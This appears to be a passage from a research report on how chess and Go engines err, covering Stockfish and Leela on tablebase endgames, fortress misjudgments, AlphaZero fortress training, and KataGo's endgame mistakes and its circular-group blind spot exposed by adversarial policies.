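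The same design would make middlegame errors harder to predict from endgame errors. The part of the network that scores a position with twenty pieces never scores one with seven or fewer. The parts share the network's earlier processing, so some errors could still have a common cause, but no tablebase can test the later processing used for the middlegame.

### How the strength setting affects the ranking

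Sadmine and colleagues wanted to compare engines of similar strength. They used an Elo rating of 2850 for both, because that was the highest rating available in Stockfish's settings. At full strength, Stockfish 15.1 is rated much higher, between 3488 and 3611 depending on the time limit (Computer Chess Index, 2026).

Stockfish converts a user's target rating into a skill level, according to the developers' description reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019). At lower skill levels, the program is designed to pick weaker moves with some probability, according to Haque's thesis. Sadmine and colleagues don't explain how they got a move from Stockfish's network without search, or whether the rating setting affected that move. If it did, some of Stockfish's errors came from this intentional weakening.

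Equal ratings don't guarantee equal strength either. Stockfish's developers calibrated the setting in games of about a minute per side plus increments, and called its link to an outside rating list a bit weak. According to Stockfish's FAQ, ratings can't be compared between groups of players that have different reference points.

The choice of Leela network clearly matters. Sadmine and colleagues don't name theirs, but its errors can be compared with those of the two networks that Haque tested, since the sets of positions are nearly the same size:

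| Ending | Haque's strong network | Haque's weak network | Leela in the comparison with Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against bare king | 0 | 109 | 173 |
| Rook against bare king | 0 | 69 | 23 |
| Queen against queen | 3,075 | 175,623 | 21,396 |

With Haque's strong network, Leela would have beaten Stockfish on three pieces instead of losing to it. Giving Leela's rank without naming the network and settings is therefore misleading.

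A modest change in strength could also remove the reversal in won positions. Leela would have been ahead with both four and five pieces if it had made 16% fewer errors in each group, as would Stockfish if it had made 41% fewer. Either change is plausible given how much the networks in the table differ.

In won positions, Stockfish erred 1.7 times as often as Leela with four pieces and 0.85 times as often with five. Matching the engines differently wouldn't necessarily remove this shift. A handicap that doubled Stockfish's error rate everywhere would leave the size of the shift unchanged. But the handicap used here worked by randomly choosing weaker moves, which does no harm where every sensible move wins and a lot of harm where only one does, so it could have affected the four-piece and five-piece positions differently.

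Search might change the ranking too. Leela stayed ahead when both engines searched 400 positions in selected four-piece sets, but Sadmine and colleagues didn't repeat that test with five pieces. Searching only 400 positions is also much further from normal play for Stockfish than for Leela, because Stockfish relies on searching quickly.

### Attacked pawns

A prediction about kinds of error could hold even if the rates and rankings change. Sadmine and colleagues looked at won positions in which Black had only a king and a pawn, and checked whether White was attacking the pawn. They expected few errors when it was under attack, because human players rarely miss the chance to take the last pawn.

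In rook against pawn, White was attacking the pawn in 9.95% of the positions Stockfish got wrong and 29.2% of those it got right. With a queen added, the shares were the 87% and 58% given earlier. Converting them into error rates shows the change more directly:

| Engine and ending | Pawn attacked | Pawn safe |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, rook against pawn | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Stockfish, queen and rook against pawn | 0.39% | 0.08% |
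| Leela, rook against pawn | 0.14% | 1.6% |
| Leela, queen and rook against pawn | 1.0% | 1.3% |

Stockfish erred more often in rook against pawn when the pawn was safe, but after White gained a queen, it erred five times as often when the pawn was under attack as when it was safe. An analyst relying on the first result would have looked for errors in the wrong positions. Sadmine and colleagues call this result a cause for concern but don't explain it. Stalemate may be involved, since Black can have no legal move once the pawn is gone, but nobody has sorted the errors to check.

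An attacked pawn was less common among Leela's errors than among its correct moves in all eight endings tested. The same was true of Stockfish in six of the eight. The four-piece endings therefore correctly predicted the direction of the effect in all six five-piece endings for Leela and in four of the six for Stockfish, but they predicted its size poorly. In rook against pawn, Leela erred about eleven times as often when the pawn was safe as when it was attacked. With a queen added, it erred only 1.3 times as often.

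In endings with a queen and another piece, an attack on the pawn doesn't make an error more likely. Sadmine and colleagues express surprise that attacked pawns appear in 40% to 50% of some sets of errors in these endings, but White also attacks the pawn in about half of the correctly played positions.

### Wins and draws

Errors can also be sorted by the correct result. In the totals from Sadmine and colleagues, both engines erred less often in drawn positions than in won ones when there were four pieces, but more often when there were five. They conclude that wins are easier for Stockfish and draws are easier for Leela, but this is true only when all the endings are combined.

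Haque's data show a similar change. In four-piece endings with a queen or a rook on each side, the raw policy did better in drawn positions than in won ones. With a pawn on each side it did about equally well in both, and in queen against rook it did much worse in draws. In the five-piece ending its error rate was 1.14% in wins and 5.19% in draws. The published rates for pawn against queen and pawn against rook don't match the total error counts, so leaving those two endings out is safer.

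### Rare decision depths

One pattern did carry over from four pieces to five. Haque and colleagues sorted positions by "decision depth", which is the distance to mate in a won position and, in a drawn position, the distance to mate after the move that loses most slowly. If a player's moves lead to a draw or to losses in 15, 15 and 17 half-moves, the decision depth is 17.

The raw policy's error rate was highest at depths where the ending has few positions. This pattern appeared in all six four-piece endings and in the five-piece sample. It held even at small depths, where checkmate is close and the right move should be easy to find.

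The likely explanation is that Leela learns less about positions whose depth is rare in an ending, because they may seldom appear in its training games. Haque didn't count these positions in the training games and lists this as future work. A position can be rare in a tablebase but common in games, because players choose their moves. Error rates based on few positions are also erratic, which could make some rare depths look worse than they are.

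A separate training experiment supports the idea that missing examples cause errors. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an earlier design that left the ends of very long games out of the main training data and searched them less deeply. The model then often failed to convert winning endgames before the move limit. These unfinished games supplied unreliable results for training, which made the problem worse. The design changed both the training data and the search, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

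An analyst can't calculate decision depth in most middlegames, because that requires knowing the distance to checkmate. The explanation based on training suggests counting how often similar positions appear in the engine's training games, which would work in middlegames too. Anyone with those games could do the count, but would first have to decide which positions are similar.

This would help find errors only in the raw policy. Once Leela searched, Haque found no connection between its error rate at a given depth and the number of positions at that depth. Most search errors occurred at large depths, but they followed no simple pattern. Haque and colleagues report in a talk that search removed all errors at depths below 35, but the thesis includes exceptions, such as a four-piece position with depth 23 that Leela got wrong after 400 simulations.

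A long win isn't always hard for the engine, either. In the longest win in the five-piece ending, White needs 131 half-moves to force checkmate. Leela's policy chose a winning move immediately, and the search never switched away from it.

Rescoring may also make Leela look better than it is in all these tests. *lc0 colab notebooks*, an unofficial guide to the software, reports that developers use rescoring for all the best Leela networks. If that includes the networks tested here, going from four pieces to five stays within the positions that the tablebases cover, but going to a middlegame doesn't.

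### When a longer search chooses a worse move

In the five-piece sample, Haque found a position where Leela first chose a winning move, then switched to a drawing one and needed more than 80,000 simulations to return to a winning move. White has a king on d5, a queen on g1 and a rook on e7. Black has a king on a8 and a queen on f5, which is giving check. Blocking the check with the rook on e5 and moving the king to d4 both win. White's other three legal moves, all by the king, draw.

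| Simulations | Move Leela prefers | Result with perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw policy) | Rook to e5 | Win |
| Up to 36 | Rook to e5 | Win |
| 37 to about 3,750 | King to d6 | Draw |
| About 3,750 to 80,187 | King to c6 | Draw |
| More than 80,187 | King to d4 | Win |

At first, rook to e5 had the highest value estimate. As the search examined more positions, the average value for king to d6, which only draws, rose above it. The estimates stayed wrong until the search went much deeper.

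Haque and colleagues had found the same fault with four pieces, so the kind of error carried over, but the amount of search needed to fix it differed. The four-piece example needed about 2,700 simulations, roughly a thirtieth as many. Another four-piece position, where both the policy and the early search were wrong, needed about 12,000.

The example also shows why an analyst shouldn't assume a move is correct just because the engine keeps choosing it in larger searches. Leela chooses the same drawing move at 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations. Someone without a tablebase might see the same result each time they added simulations and conclude that the move was correct.

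Stockfish's search can fail for a different reason, because it skips so many moves. Its FAQ estimates that at a depth of 50 half-moves, Stockfish 15.1 considers on average about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 moves that are usually legal in a position, so it can miss a short checkmate that a simpler search would find. Errors in Leela's value estimates are therefore of little use for predicting which moves Stockfish's search will overlook.

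### Newer versions

These results come from old engines. Haque's strong network dates from no later than May 2021, and Stockfish 15.1 came out in December 2022. Stockfish 19 followed in September 2026, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026). No one appears to have published a repeat of the Alberta tests with versions from 2025 or 2026.

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) compares Stockfish 17's moves with the first moves of puzzle solutions. This comparison doesn't give an error rate on solved endgames, and a move that differs from a puzzle's solution isn't always an error that changes the outcome.

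*Tablebase suggestion*, a TalkChess forum thread active in February 2026, includes the results of 50,000 fast games between Stockfish with and without six-piece tablebases. The version without them scored 1.26 Elo points lower, with a margin of error of 1.46. A user in another thread, *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*, argues that engines are now so strong that tablebases make no measurable difference, but adds that endgame knowledge has always been hard to measure.

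The 50,000 games suggest that Stockfish's errors with six or fewer pieces rarely lose it points in fast games. They don't show that it makes few errors across all legal positions, because most of those positions never arise in play. Looking up positions also takes time, which could hide some of the benefit of perfect endgame play.

Developers were still working on endgame faults in May 2026, when they changed Stockfish's search as a result of an investigation into "search explosions and endgame paralysis" (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260519-1638*, 2026).

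The most informative way to repeat the Alberta tests would be to run current engines at full strength and add samples of many six-piece and seven-piece endings. Extrapolated to six pieces, Haque's figures give a raw error rate of about 15%, while Sadmine and colleagues' figures give about 3% for Leela and 2% for Stockfish. The tablebases needed to check these predictions already exist.

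## Fortresses in small endgames and on crowded boards

In a fortress, one side is far behind in material but the other side can't break through. Engines often score these drawn positions as wins for the stronger side. They make this mistake with a handful of pieces on the board and with twenty, so it is the best candidate for an error that solved endgames could predict in larger positions.

### A four-piece fortress

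Suppose White has a king on g5, a bishop on d3 and a pawn on h6, and Black has only a king on h8. By the usual count, with three points for a bishop and one for a pawn, White is four pawns ahead. The tablebases list the position as a draw, and it is simple enough to prove by hand:

- White can't attack h8. The bishop moves only on light squares and h8 is dark, while a pawn on the h-file attacks only squares on the g-file.
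- If the black king steps off h8, it can always step back. The white king could prevent this only from g8, g7 or h7. The black king is then on one of those squares itself and next to the other two, and kings can't stand next to each other.
- If the pawn promotes on h8, the black king captures the new piece, which nothing can protect.

Black can therefore move the king off h8 and back forever, unless stalemate ends the game in a draw first.

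Any proof that a fortress holds describes a set of positions, none of them checkmate, and shows that after every move by the attacker the defender has a reply that leads back into the set. A tablebase establishes the same result by checking every position.

The proof doesn't depend on the number of bishops. If White had three more light-squared bishops, there would be seven pieces on the board and White would be ahead by the equivalent of 13 pawns, but the position would still be a draw. A fifth bishop would make too many pieces for the seven-piece tables, but the proof would still apply.

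Programs have misjudged drawn endings with only a few pieces. In a 1979 game described by ChessBase, the international master David Levy had a queen against the program CHESS 4.8's pawn on the seventh rank. The program scored its position as completely lost but defended perfectly and drew. Datta's column in Business Standard describes a five-piece ending, a queen against a rook protected by a pawn, that engines often misjudge while still finding the best moves. The column gives no figures for how often this happens.

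A harder example from Zahavy and colleagues' test set is a 1953 study by Pechenkin, in which White has two knights and a pawn against a queen and a pawn. The black king can't get past e2 or f4, and the queen can't take away the white king's squares in the corner. The set lists the position as a draw, and because it has seven pieces, anyone can check that in a tablebase.

### Why searching deeper doesn't help

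An engine reaches the wrong score in several steps:

1. The evaluation is high because one side has much more material. A neural network presumably learns this from its training games, where that much extra material nearly always wins.
2. The stronger side has many harmless moves, and each leads to a position with about the same score.
3. The search could find a draw by repetition, but it assumes that the stronger side will avoid one, and with several free pieces that side can avoid repeating a position for a long time.
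4. The search therefore returns roughly the same high score at every depth until the 50-move rule comes into view. That can be 100 half-moves away, far beyond the usual depth of a search, and any spare pawn move or sacrifice restarts the count.

Monroe and Chalmers report a fortress game in which Stockfish's score stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves. They estimate that a score of three pawns corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%.

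Monte Carlo tree search doesn't avoid the problem. Leela Chess Zero's 2018 post *Achilles heel of Chess engines* explains why people had hoped it would. The original Monte Carlo method plays random games to the end, and in a fortress many of those games would be drawn. Leela instead averages its network's value estimates, and an average of overly high estimates is still too high. The post reported that Leela at the time did no better on fortresses than older engines.

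Tablebases don't help much during the search either, because enough pieces may never come off the board to reach them. Checkers programs have the same difficulty. fierz (2021), in *Fortress detection?*, asked how a program could recognise a fortress in which the stronger side shuffles around. Another user tried KingsRow with an eight-piece endgame database, and it still gave the stronger side a winning score.

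### The Penrose position

The Penrose position has 17 pieces, but it can be proved in the same way as the four-piece ending. White has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black's king, queen, two rooks and five pawns are packed together on the left side of the board, while its three bishops can move freely.

- The black queen and rooks can't move, because other black pieces fill every square next to them that they could move to.
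- The only empty square next to the black king is b7, and the pawn on c6 guards it.
- The black pawns can't advance, and they have nothing to capture as long as the white king avoids a few dark squares.
- All three bishops are on dark squares and all four white pawns are on light squares, so the bishops can never capture a pawn.

White moves the king back and forth between e2 and d1. Both squares are light, so the dark-squared bishops can never give check. Only the white king and the bishops move. Three bishops can occupy the 32 dark squares in at most 4,960 ways. With two squares for the white king, that makes fewer than 10,000 arrangements, which a program could go through almost instantly.

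White therefore can't lose. According to ChessBase, engines put Black 25 to 30 pawns ahead, which the proof shows is an error. The Penrose position is checkable in the sense used here, even though it has far too many pieces for any tablebase.

Zahavy and colleagues varied the position and noted how a web version of Stockfish, running below full strength, scored each version. It correctly scored the position as a draw with one black bishop but got it wrong with two. The same change happened when they replaced the queen with a third rook.

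With three pawns in place of the second bishop, Stockfish recognised the draw again, even though the material was worth the same, so material isn't the whole explanation. The reason may be that a bishop has many more harmless moves than three pawns, which take the search longer to exhaust. But Stockfish failed when a fourth pawn was added, which fits Zahavy and colleagues' alternative suggestion that engines misjudge positions above some threshold of material. These were informal notes on single positions, so they can't settle which explanation is right.

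### Fortresses that nobody has proved

The arguments for most fortresses on crowded boards are weaker. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) describes an April 2025 game between Stockfish and Leela. Stockfish, playing White, had a rook for a bishop and a pawn, as well as an attack on the king, and it scored the position as essentially a certain win. On move 47 Leela captured on f5 with its queen and let a pawn recapture. It then put a bishop on f6 and a rook on e7.

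McShane argues that White's queen and rooks had no square through which to enter Black's position. Stockfish shuffled them around for the next 32 moves. On move 83 it sacrificed a rook to open the position, which McShane calls the only try, but Leela's remaining pieces covered all the squares the queen needed. The game ended in a draw after 132 moves.

McShane's argument isn't a proof, because it covers only one sacrifice and a proof would have to cover every possible sacrifice at every point. The draw itself shows only that Stockfish didn't find a win. There is good evidence that Stockfish misevaluated the position, but the game doesn't show that it made an error that changed the outcome. It may have missed a win before move 47, or the position may have been drawn for a long time.

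Human arguments tend to fail at sacrifices. Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster who worked on Deep Blue, composed a study in 2006 in which White gives up a rook for a knight and then closes the position with a pawn. He first thought this drew. But Black can decline the rook and bring its own rook to the h-file before White is ready, and will eventually enter at h1.

The corrected version, which ChessBase published in 2017, has 19 pieces. White again captures the knight on b7 with the rook, and Black again declines to take the rook. White closes the position with g3, checks on b6 and then offers the rook a second time, on h6. Black's king has to take it, which gives White time to bring its own king to g2, where it guards the h-file. Black can still give up a rook on b4 to try to free a pawn, but in a line that one reader posted, the white king stops the pawn. The analysis is careful and covers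 Black's main tries, but it isn't exhaustive, and the same composer had already been wrong about a similar position.

Other positions look like fortresses but aren't. In one by Árpád Rusz, included in the Leela post, each side has seven pawns and White has an extra knight. White wins by moving the king and knight around until Black has to move at the wrong moment, then offering the knight on h4 on move 19. Paul Lamford composed a similar trap in 1981. A ChessBase reader remarked that a human would probably call both the Illescas and Lamford positions drawn and a computer would call both won, so each would be right about only one of them.

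### Detecting fortresses from flat scores

In a won position, an engine's score usually rises as it searches deeper, because the search gets closer to a decisive gain, but in a fortress the score doesn't rise. Illescas suggested using this as a test, concluding that there is no win if several of the best moves have the same score and that score stays stable as the search deepens.

Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, tested the idea on twelve positions that the trainer Mark Dvoretsky had called fortresses in an endgame manual. They ran two leading programs of the time, Rybka and Houdini, at depths from 2 to 20 half-moves. In all twelve positions, both programs' scores levelled off at some depth. In another fortress, where White had a queen against a bishop, Rybka's score varied by only 0.06 pawns over the whole range.

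They didn't run a matching set of won positions, so the experiment doesn't give a rate of false alarms. Their paper does contain two examples of them:

- The program that gave every won position of king and rook against king the same score was Rybka 2.1c. At a depth of ten half-moves it failed to win 19 games out of 100 from positions where mate was possible in 16 moves. With a search of only two half-moves, where the scores weren't flat, it won every game from randomly chosen positions.
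- In a blocked position from Dvoretsky's manual, White wins by sacrificing two of three remaining pawns, starting with g3 to g4. Rybka's scores for its preferred moves stayed flat, and it didn't recommend the winning move even at a depth of 30.

For the second problem, Guid and Bratko suggest that when the best moves have flat scores, the engine should compute exact scores for all legal moves and look for one whose score is rising, even if it is still low. With that setting, g4 became Rybka's first choice at depth 17. This takes much longer than a normal search.

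The forum thread *Endgame fortress handling* explains that scores in real fortresses also drift a little as pieces become more or less mobile. It proposes treating a position as a fortress if the score has risen by less than half a pawn over the last ten moves. A larger tolerance catches more fortresses but also flags more slow wins.

Real fortresses are rare, so even a low rate of false alarms can make most of a detector's alarms wrong. As an invented example, suppose 100 out of 100,000 positions with a high score are fortresses, and a detector finds all 100 but also flags 1% of the wins. It would raise about 1,100 alarms, and only about 9% of them would be correct.

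Tablebases could supply the missing control set. A researcher could collect seven-piece positions that an engine scores as clearly won, use a tablebase to separate the real wins from the draws, and choose the tolerance that best distinguishes them. No one appears to have published such a calibration or tested one on positions with more pieces.

The false-alarm rate would probably be different on crowded boards. They have more pawns to sacrifice, so a flat score is more likely to hide a breakthrough like the one that begins 37 half-moves into the solution of Rusz's position. Each extra half-move of depth also takes more computation when there are more legal moves. Guid and Bratko note that fortresses usually arise with fewer pieces, where searching takes little computation. The eight-piece tables for positions with opposed pawns would be a sensible next test, since many fortresses depend on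 blocked pawns.

### Training AlphaZero on fortresses

The most direct evidence on whether errors in one fortress predict errors in another comes from Zahavy and colleagues. AlphaZero searched each of their 53 positions and estimated its value on a scale where 0 is a loss, 0.5 a draw and 1 a win. An estimate counted as correct if it was close enough to the true value, so the test measured misevaluations rather than wrong moves.

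The 3.64% success rate given earlier is less certain than it looks. An appendix to the same work reports 40.88% for AlphaZero, apparently with the same training setup and the same search of a million positions. The text gives the scoring tolerance as "0.25 or 0.1", which might explain part of the difference. Also, 3.64% is 2 out of 55, and no number of correct answers out of 53 gives that figure. The appendix allows a comparison between engines:

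| Program | About 2 minutes per position | About 20 minutes per position |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30% | 32% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42% | 57% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54% | 58% |
| AlphaZero | 41% | 45% |

Crystal is a version of Stockfish with added code for detecting fortresses. It scores clearly higher than Stockfish 15 in the short test but only slightly higher in the long one. AlphaZero's two results come from differently trained versions, so the extra search may not explain its improvement. All these scores are poor, because 46 of the 53 positions are draws and a program that called every position a draw would score 87%.

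Zahavy and colleagues then let AlphaZero start half of its training games from puzzle positions, without telling it the solutions. These were the results:

| Training positions | Test positions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All 53 | The same 53 | 96.23% |
| 36 chosen at random | The other 17 | 88.24% |
| 36, without the Penrose position and its variants | The Penrose position and its 16 variants | 11.76% |

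In the random split, most test positions were closely related to training positions. AlphaZero got 15 of 17 right, about as many as it would have got by calling every position a draw. In the last row it got 2 of 17 right, even though its training included a second Penrose-type position with its variants and two dozen other fortresses and blocked positions.

These results count against predicting errors by kind. What AlphaZero learned from some of these positions hardly helped with the others, even though a chess player sees the same idea in all of them. "Fortress" may therefore be too broad a type for the equal-rates condition to hold, and an engine that handles every seven-piece fortress correctly could still fail on the Penrose position. Because AlphaZero's starting score is uncertain, it is hard to tell whether the training helped at all on the last test, but 2 out of 17 is poor either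 way.

Another change to training supports the explanation based on the 50-move rule. Zahavy and colleagues started some training games with up to 80 of the 100 half-moves already counted, so that a draw was much closer. AlphaZero then got all 53 positions right, two more than before. Because it had trained on the same positions, this shows that the network can learn them but doesn't show whether it can recognise new ones.

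They also trained a team of ten AlphaZero players to play in different styles. With the longer search, the main player got 50% of the positions right, and at least one of the ten was right in 55%. If the players erred independently, and each was right only 20% of the time, at least one would be right in 89% of the positions. The players' errors overlap a great deal, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right about a fortress.

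### When the wrong score costs points

A wrong score is most dangerous before the fortress exists, when a player has to decide whether to enter one.

The stronger side typically errs by taking material when doing so gives up the win. In a 1970 game, László Hazai, playing Black, offered Arshak Petrosian a queen for a knight. Petrosian took it, Hazai closed the last open file, and the game was drawn. According to Dvoretsky's analysis, Petrosian could have won by leaving the queen alone and bringing his king and knight around to attack a pawn on a5. Guid and Bratko report that the leading programs of 2012 all took the queen too. If Dvoretsky is right, taking it turned a win into a draw on a board with 22 pieces.

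An engine playing the weaker side errs by missing the sacrifice that builds the fortress. ChessBase gives a position in which White, far behind, can draw only by giving up a bishop on a4 and then pushing pawns until the whole board is locked. In 2017, engines chose another move and lost.

Engines also disagree about the same fortress. A ChessBase reader reported that the engine Chiron solved Illescas's study instantly and scored it as exactly level, while other readers' copies of Stockfish scored Black as well ahead. Chiron has special code for detecting blocked pawns. When an error depends on whether a programmer wrote such code, finding it in one engine is little help in predicting errors in another, even if the position has few enough pieces for a tablebase.

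Recent work on Stockfish may have reduced the problem. The pattern-based adjustments in Stockfish 18's search could help, because many positions in a fortress resemble each other. In version 19, the developers removed a second, smaller network that had performed poorly in some positions, but they made no new claim about fortresses.

The most recent comparison is an informal one from a forum thread, *The bleeding edge Stockfish seems to have a tactical improvement* (2026). A user tested a March 2026 development version of Stockfish and Leela on a study in which White has to draw. Leela found the right first move at once but didn't score the position as a draw until the user had played through to White's tenth move. Stockfish scored it as a draw at White's eighth move and kept that score when the user went back to the start.

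These hand-picked positions can't show how common the error is. Researchers could measure this in small endgames by counting the drawn tablebase positions that an engine scores as clearly won. They could then separate the positions where the wrong score leads to a wrong move from those where it doesn't.

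## KataGo's errors in solved Go endgames and in the middlegame

Fortresses on crowded boards are hard to use as evidence because people can rarely prove the right result. In Go, researchers have demonstrated serious errors by a single engine, KataGo, both in solved endgames and in the middlegame. KataGo is a leading open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design and plays far better than any human.

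In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it. The player with the higher score wins, and a fixed adjustment to the score usually includes half a point, which rules out draws.

### Solving a Go endgame region by region

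Chess endgames have few pieces, but a Go board fills up as the game goes on, so nobody can build tablebases for Go. Haque and colleagues note that exact solutions exist only for small boards and for endgames in which stones that can never be captured divide the board into regions where moves don't affect the other regions.

Martin Müller's method for solving them, decomposition search, dates from the 1990s. Husna (2024), in *Analyzing KataGo*, describes how it works:

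1. The program finds the stones and territory that are provably safe.
2. It treats each connected patch of remaining points as a separate small game.
3. It searches each small game, allowing one player several moves in a row there, because the other may be playing elsewhere.
4. It works out how much each move gains and plays one that gains at least as much as any other. Sometimes two gains can't be ranked without looking at the rest of the board, and the program then searches just those candidates.

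Ten regions with 100 possible positions each can combine into 10²⁰ whole-board positions, but the program only has to examine 1,000 local ones.

In an invented example, three regions are worth 4, 3 and 2 points to whoever plays there first. White moves first and takes the 4, Black takes the 3 and White takes the 2, so White gains 3 points overall. If White starts with the 3 instead, Black takes the 4 and White takes the 2, so White gains only 1 point. If Black is 2.5 points ahead on the rest of the board, White wins by half a point with the first order and loses by a point and a half with the second.

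### KataGo's error rate in solved endgames

In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested the engine on 22 problems from Berlekamp and Wolfe's book *Mathematical Go*. The problems are hard even for experts. According to Husna, Berlekamp once beat a Japanese champion from an endgame position of this sort, then swapped sides and won again. In every problem, White is to move and can win by half a point, so a move that gives up even one point loses the game.

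The solver couldn't prove enough stones safe in the original diagrams, so the tests also used modified versions with the same local values and clearer boundaries. Husna and Müller then had the solver play perfect games from nine of the modified problems, which gave 126 more positions. Simplified versions of the largest problem gave another 371.

They compared a strong KataGo network with a small, weak one. A visit is one step of the search, and the percentages are averages over five runs:

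| Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 40% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| 22 modified problems | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| 126 from perfect games | 78.4% | 84% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| 371 from the simplified problem | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The strong network's error rate without search was 42% on the first set and 0.4% on the last. Most of the original problems have only one or two winning moves, while positions in the last two sets often have four to ten and tend to have fewer contested points. The strong network made mistakes only in the larger endgames, while the weak one made one with just three points left to settle.

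Some errors in the larger sets lose a point without changing the winner. In one of the 371 positions, KataGo did not find the solution at any search budget, but Black was to move and was already losing.

Playing an endgame to its finish is harder than finding one good move. KataGo played White against the solver from 120 won positions in the perfect-games set and kept the win in 109, or 90.8%. Its search budget was 100 visits per move according to Husna's thesis, but 500 according to the later paper. If KataGo chose correctly 98.3% of the time and its errors were independent, it would keep a win through five or six decisions about 91% of the time.

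The errors probably aren't independent, because all 120 positions come from nine games. One misjudged region could account for several of the 11 losses, so the 90.8% is a much rougher estimate than 120 positions from separate games would give.

### Captures, corridors and longer searches

KataGo's typical endgame error is to make a simple capture when another move is worth slightly more. Husna and Müller found this error most often in endgames with long corridors, narrow passages where several moves have similar values. In one fairly simple position, only G1 wins, but the strong network gave the losing move E3 a probability 0.34 higher than G1. Husna and Müller don't count how many of the errors fit this description.

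The same weakness also appears in positions where it does no harm. In 345 of the positions from the simplified problem, KataGo's strong network without search always kept the best possible result. It chose the move with the largest gain only 73% of the time, because other moves were also good enough to keep that result. An audit that recorded only results would find no errors in these positions and would miss a weakness that can lose games when the margin is thinner.

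Husna and Müller then doubled the search budget ten times, from 100 to 102,400 visits. The weak network improved steadily but reached only about 60% on the original and modified problems. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. The size of the decline is uncertain because one problem in a set of 22 changes the score by 4.5 percentage points, and results varied between runs.

More search can lead KataGo to a worse move, as it sometimes did for Leela in chess. In the modified version of the largest problem, which has 29 regions, KataGo began choosing a winning move after 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one in longer searches. In another problem, it never found the only winning move in more than 200,000 visits. It estimated its chance of winning at 30% to 34%, although perfect play wins.

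### A blind spot for circular groups

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. An adversary learns from games against a fixed copy of KataGo and can query KataGo's network while it searches. The first adversary won through a technicality about when to end the game, which a simple rule fixed. The second exposed a real error in how KataGo judged the board.

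In those games KataGo surrounds some of the adversary's stones with a large ring of its own stones. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as alive even though it is in danger, and the adversary captures it and wins.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, already a superhuman setting. When KataGo used 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs.

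Humans can exploit the same weakness. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. People have since beaten several other strong Go programs in the same way.

### Why the finished game proves the error

The decisive mistake in KataGo's losses to the adversary is simple enough to check by hand. A lost game doesn't normally show where the loser went wrong, or even that the loser ever had a winning position. In these games, before the adversary captures KataGo's ring of stones, KataGo can capture the stones inside it, which have few empty points around them and can't escape. That would save the ring and leave KataGo well ahead, but KataGo plays elsewhere and loses the ring and the game.

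A person can follow both continuations to the end and count the score. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) says that an amateur would make the right choice virtually every time. Comparing the two scores establishes that KataGo made an error that changed the outcome, on a board far too complex for an endgame solver, without comparing its judgments of related positions.

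It is harder to say when the misjudgment began. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. A hundred moves earlier, 99% may have been right assuming perfect play, which could still have won, but it was wrong as a forecast of how KataGo would play. A high estimate can be proved wrong about the position only once the ring can no longer be saved.

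### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with circular groups, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired network, and it started winning again with a slightly different circular group.

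Tseng and colleagues repeated this contest with newer networks and tried two other repairs. One was nine rounds of alternating training, in which KataGo learned to beat an adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. The other replaced the network's design. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that it learned a local test for living groups that failed on large ones. A transformer can relate distant points directly. The table gives the results of the circular attacks:

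| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, added positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, added positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, added positions | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024, added positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did help. After the developers added positions from the adversary that had won 65% of its games, that adversary won only 3% against the May 2024 network. The 75% win rate in the table is for a new adversary, which needed only 9% of the computing that went into KataGo. The version with nine rounds of training was also harder to beat when it searched more. Another new adversary won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

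The rings in these attacks vary in size, shape and contents. A person who can handle one can handle them all, but KataGo has to learn each variation more or less separately. Likewise, training AlphaZero on some fortress positions barely helped it with another, the Penrose position.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines convolutional and transformer designs in one network. On 24 games from the original attack, the estimated probability of a successful attack was 24% against the mixed network, compared with 70% against a plain convolutional network. This is promising, but KataGo's earlier repairs also worked against known attacks. A harder test would be to train a new adversary against the mixed network.

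In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025), Shih, Wu and colleagues still listed the attacks on KataGo among the known imperfections of AlphaZero-style programs. The newest network in the published attacks dates from May 2024. The KataGo project also began releasing a larger and stronger design that month, but Tseng and colleagues didn't test it. The published results therefore don't show whether KataGo's 2025 and 2026 networks would withstand a new adversary.

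### Comparing the two sets of errors

The same network probably makes both the endgame errors and the circular-group errors. Husna's strong network had trained for about 5,832 million steps, and Tseng and colleagues report that one of their adversaries beat every network of that design up to about 9,432 million steps.

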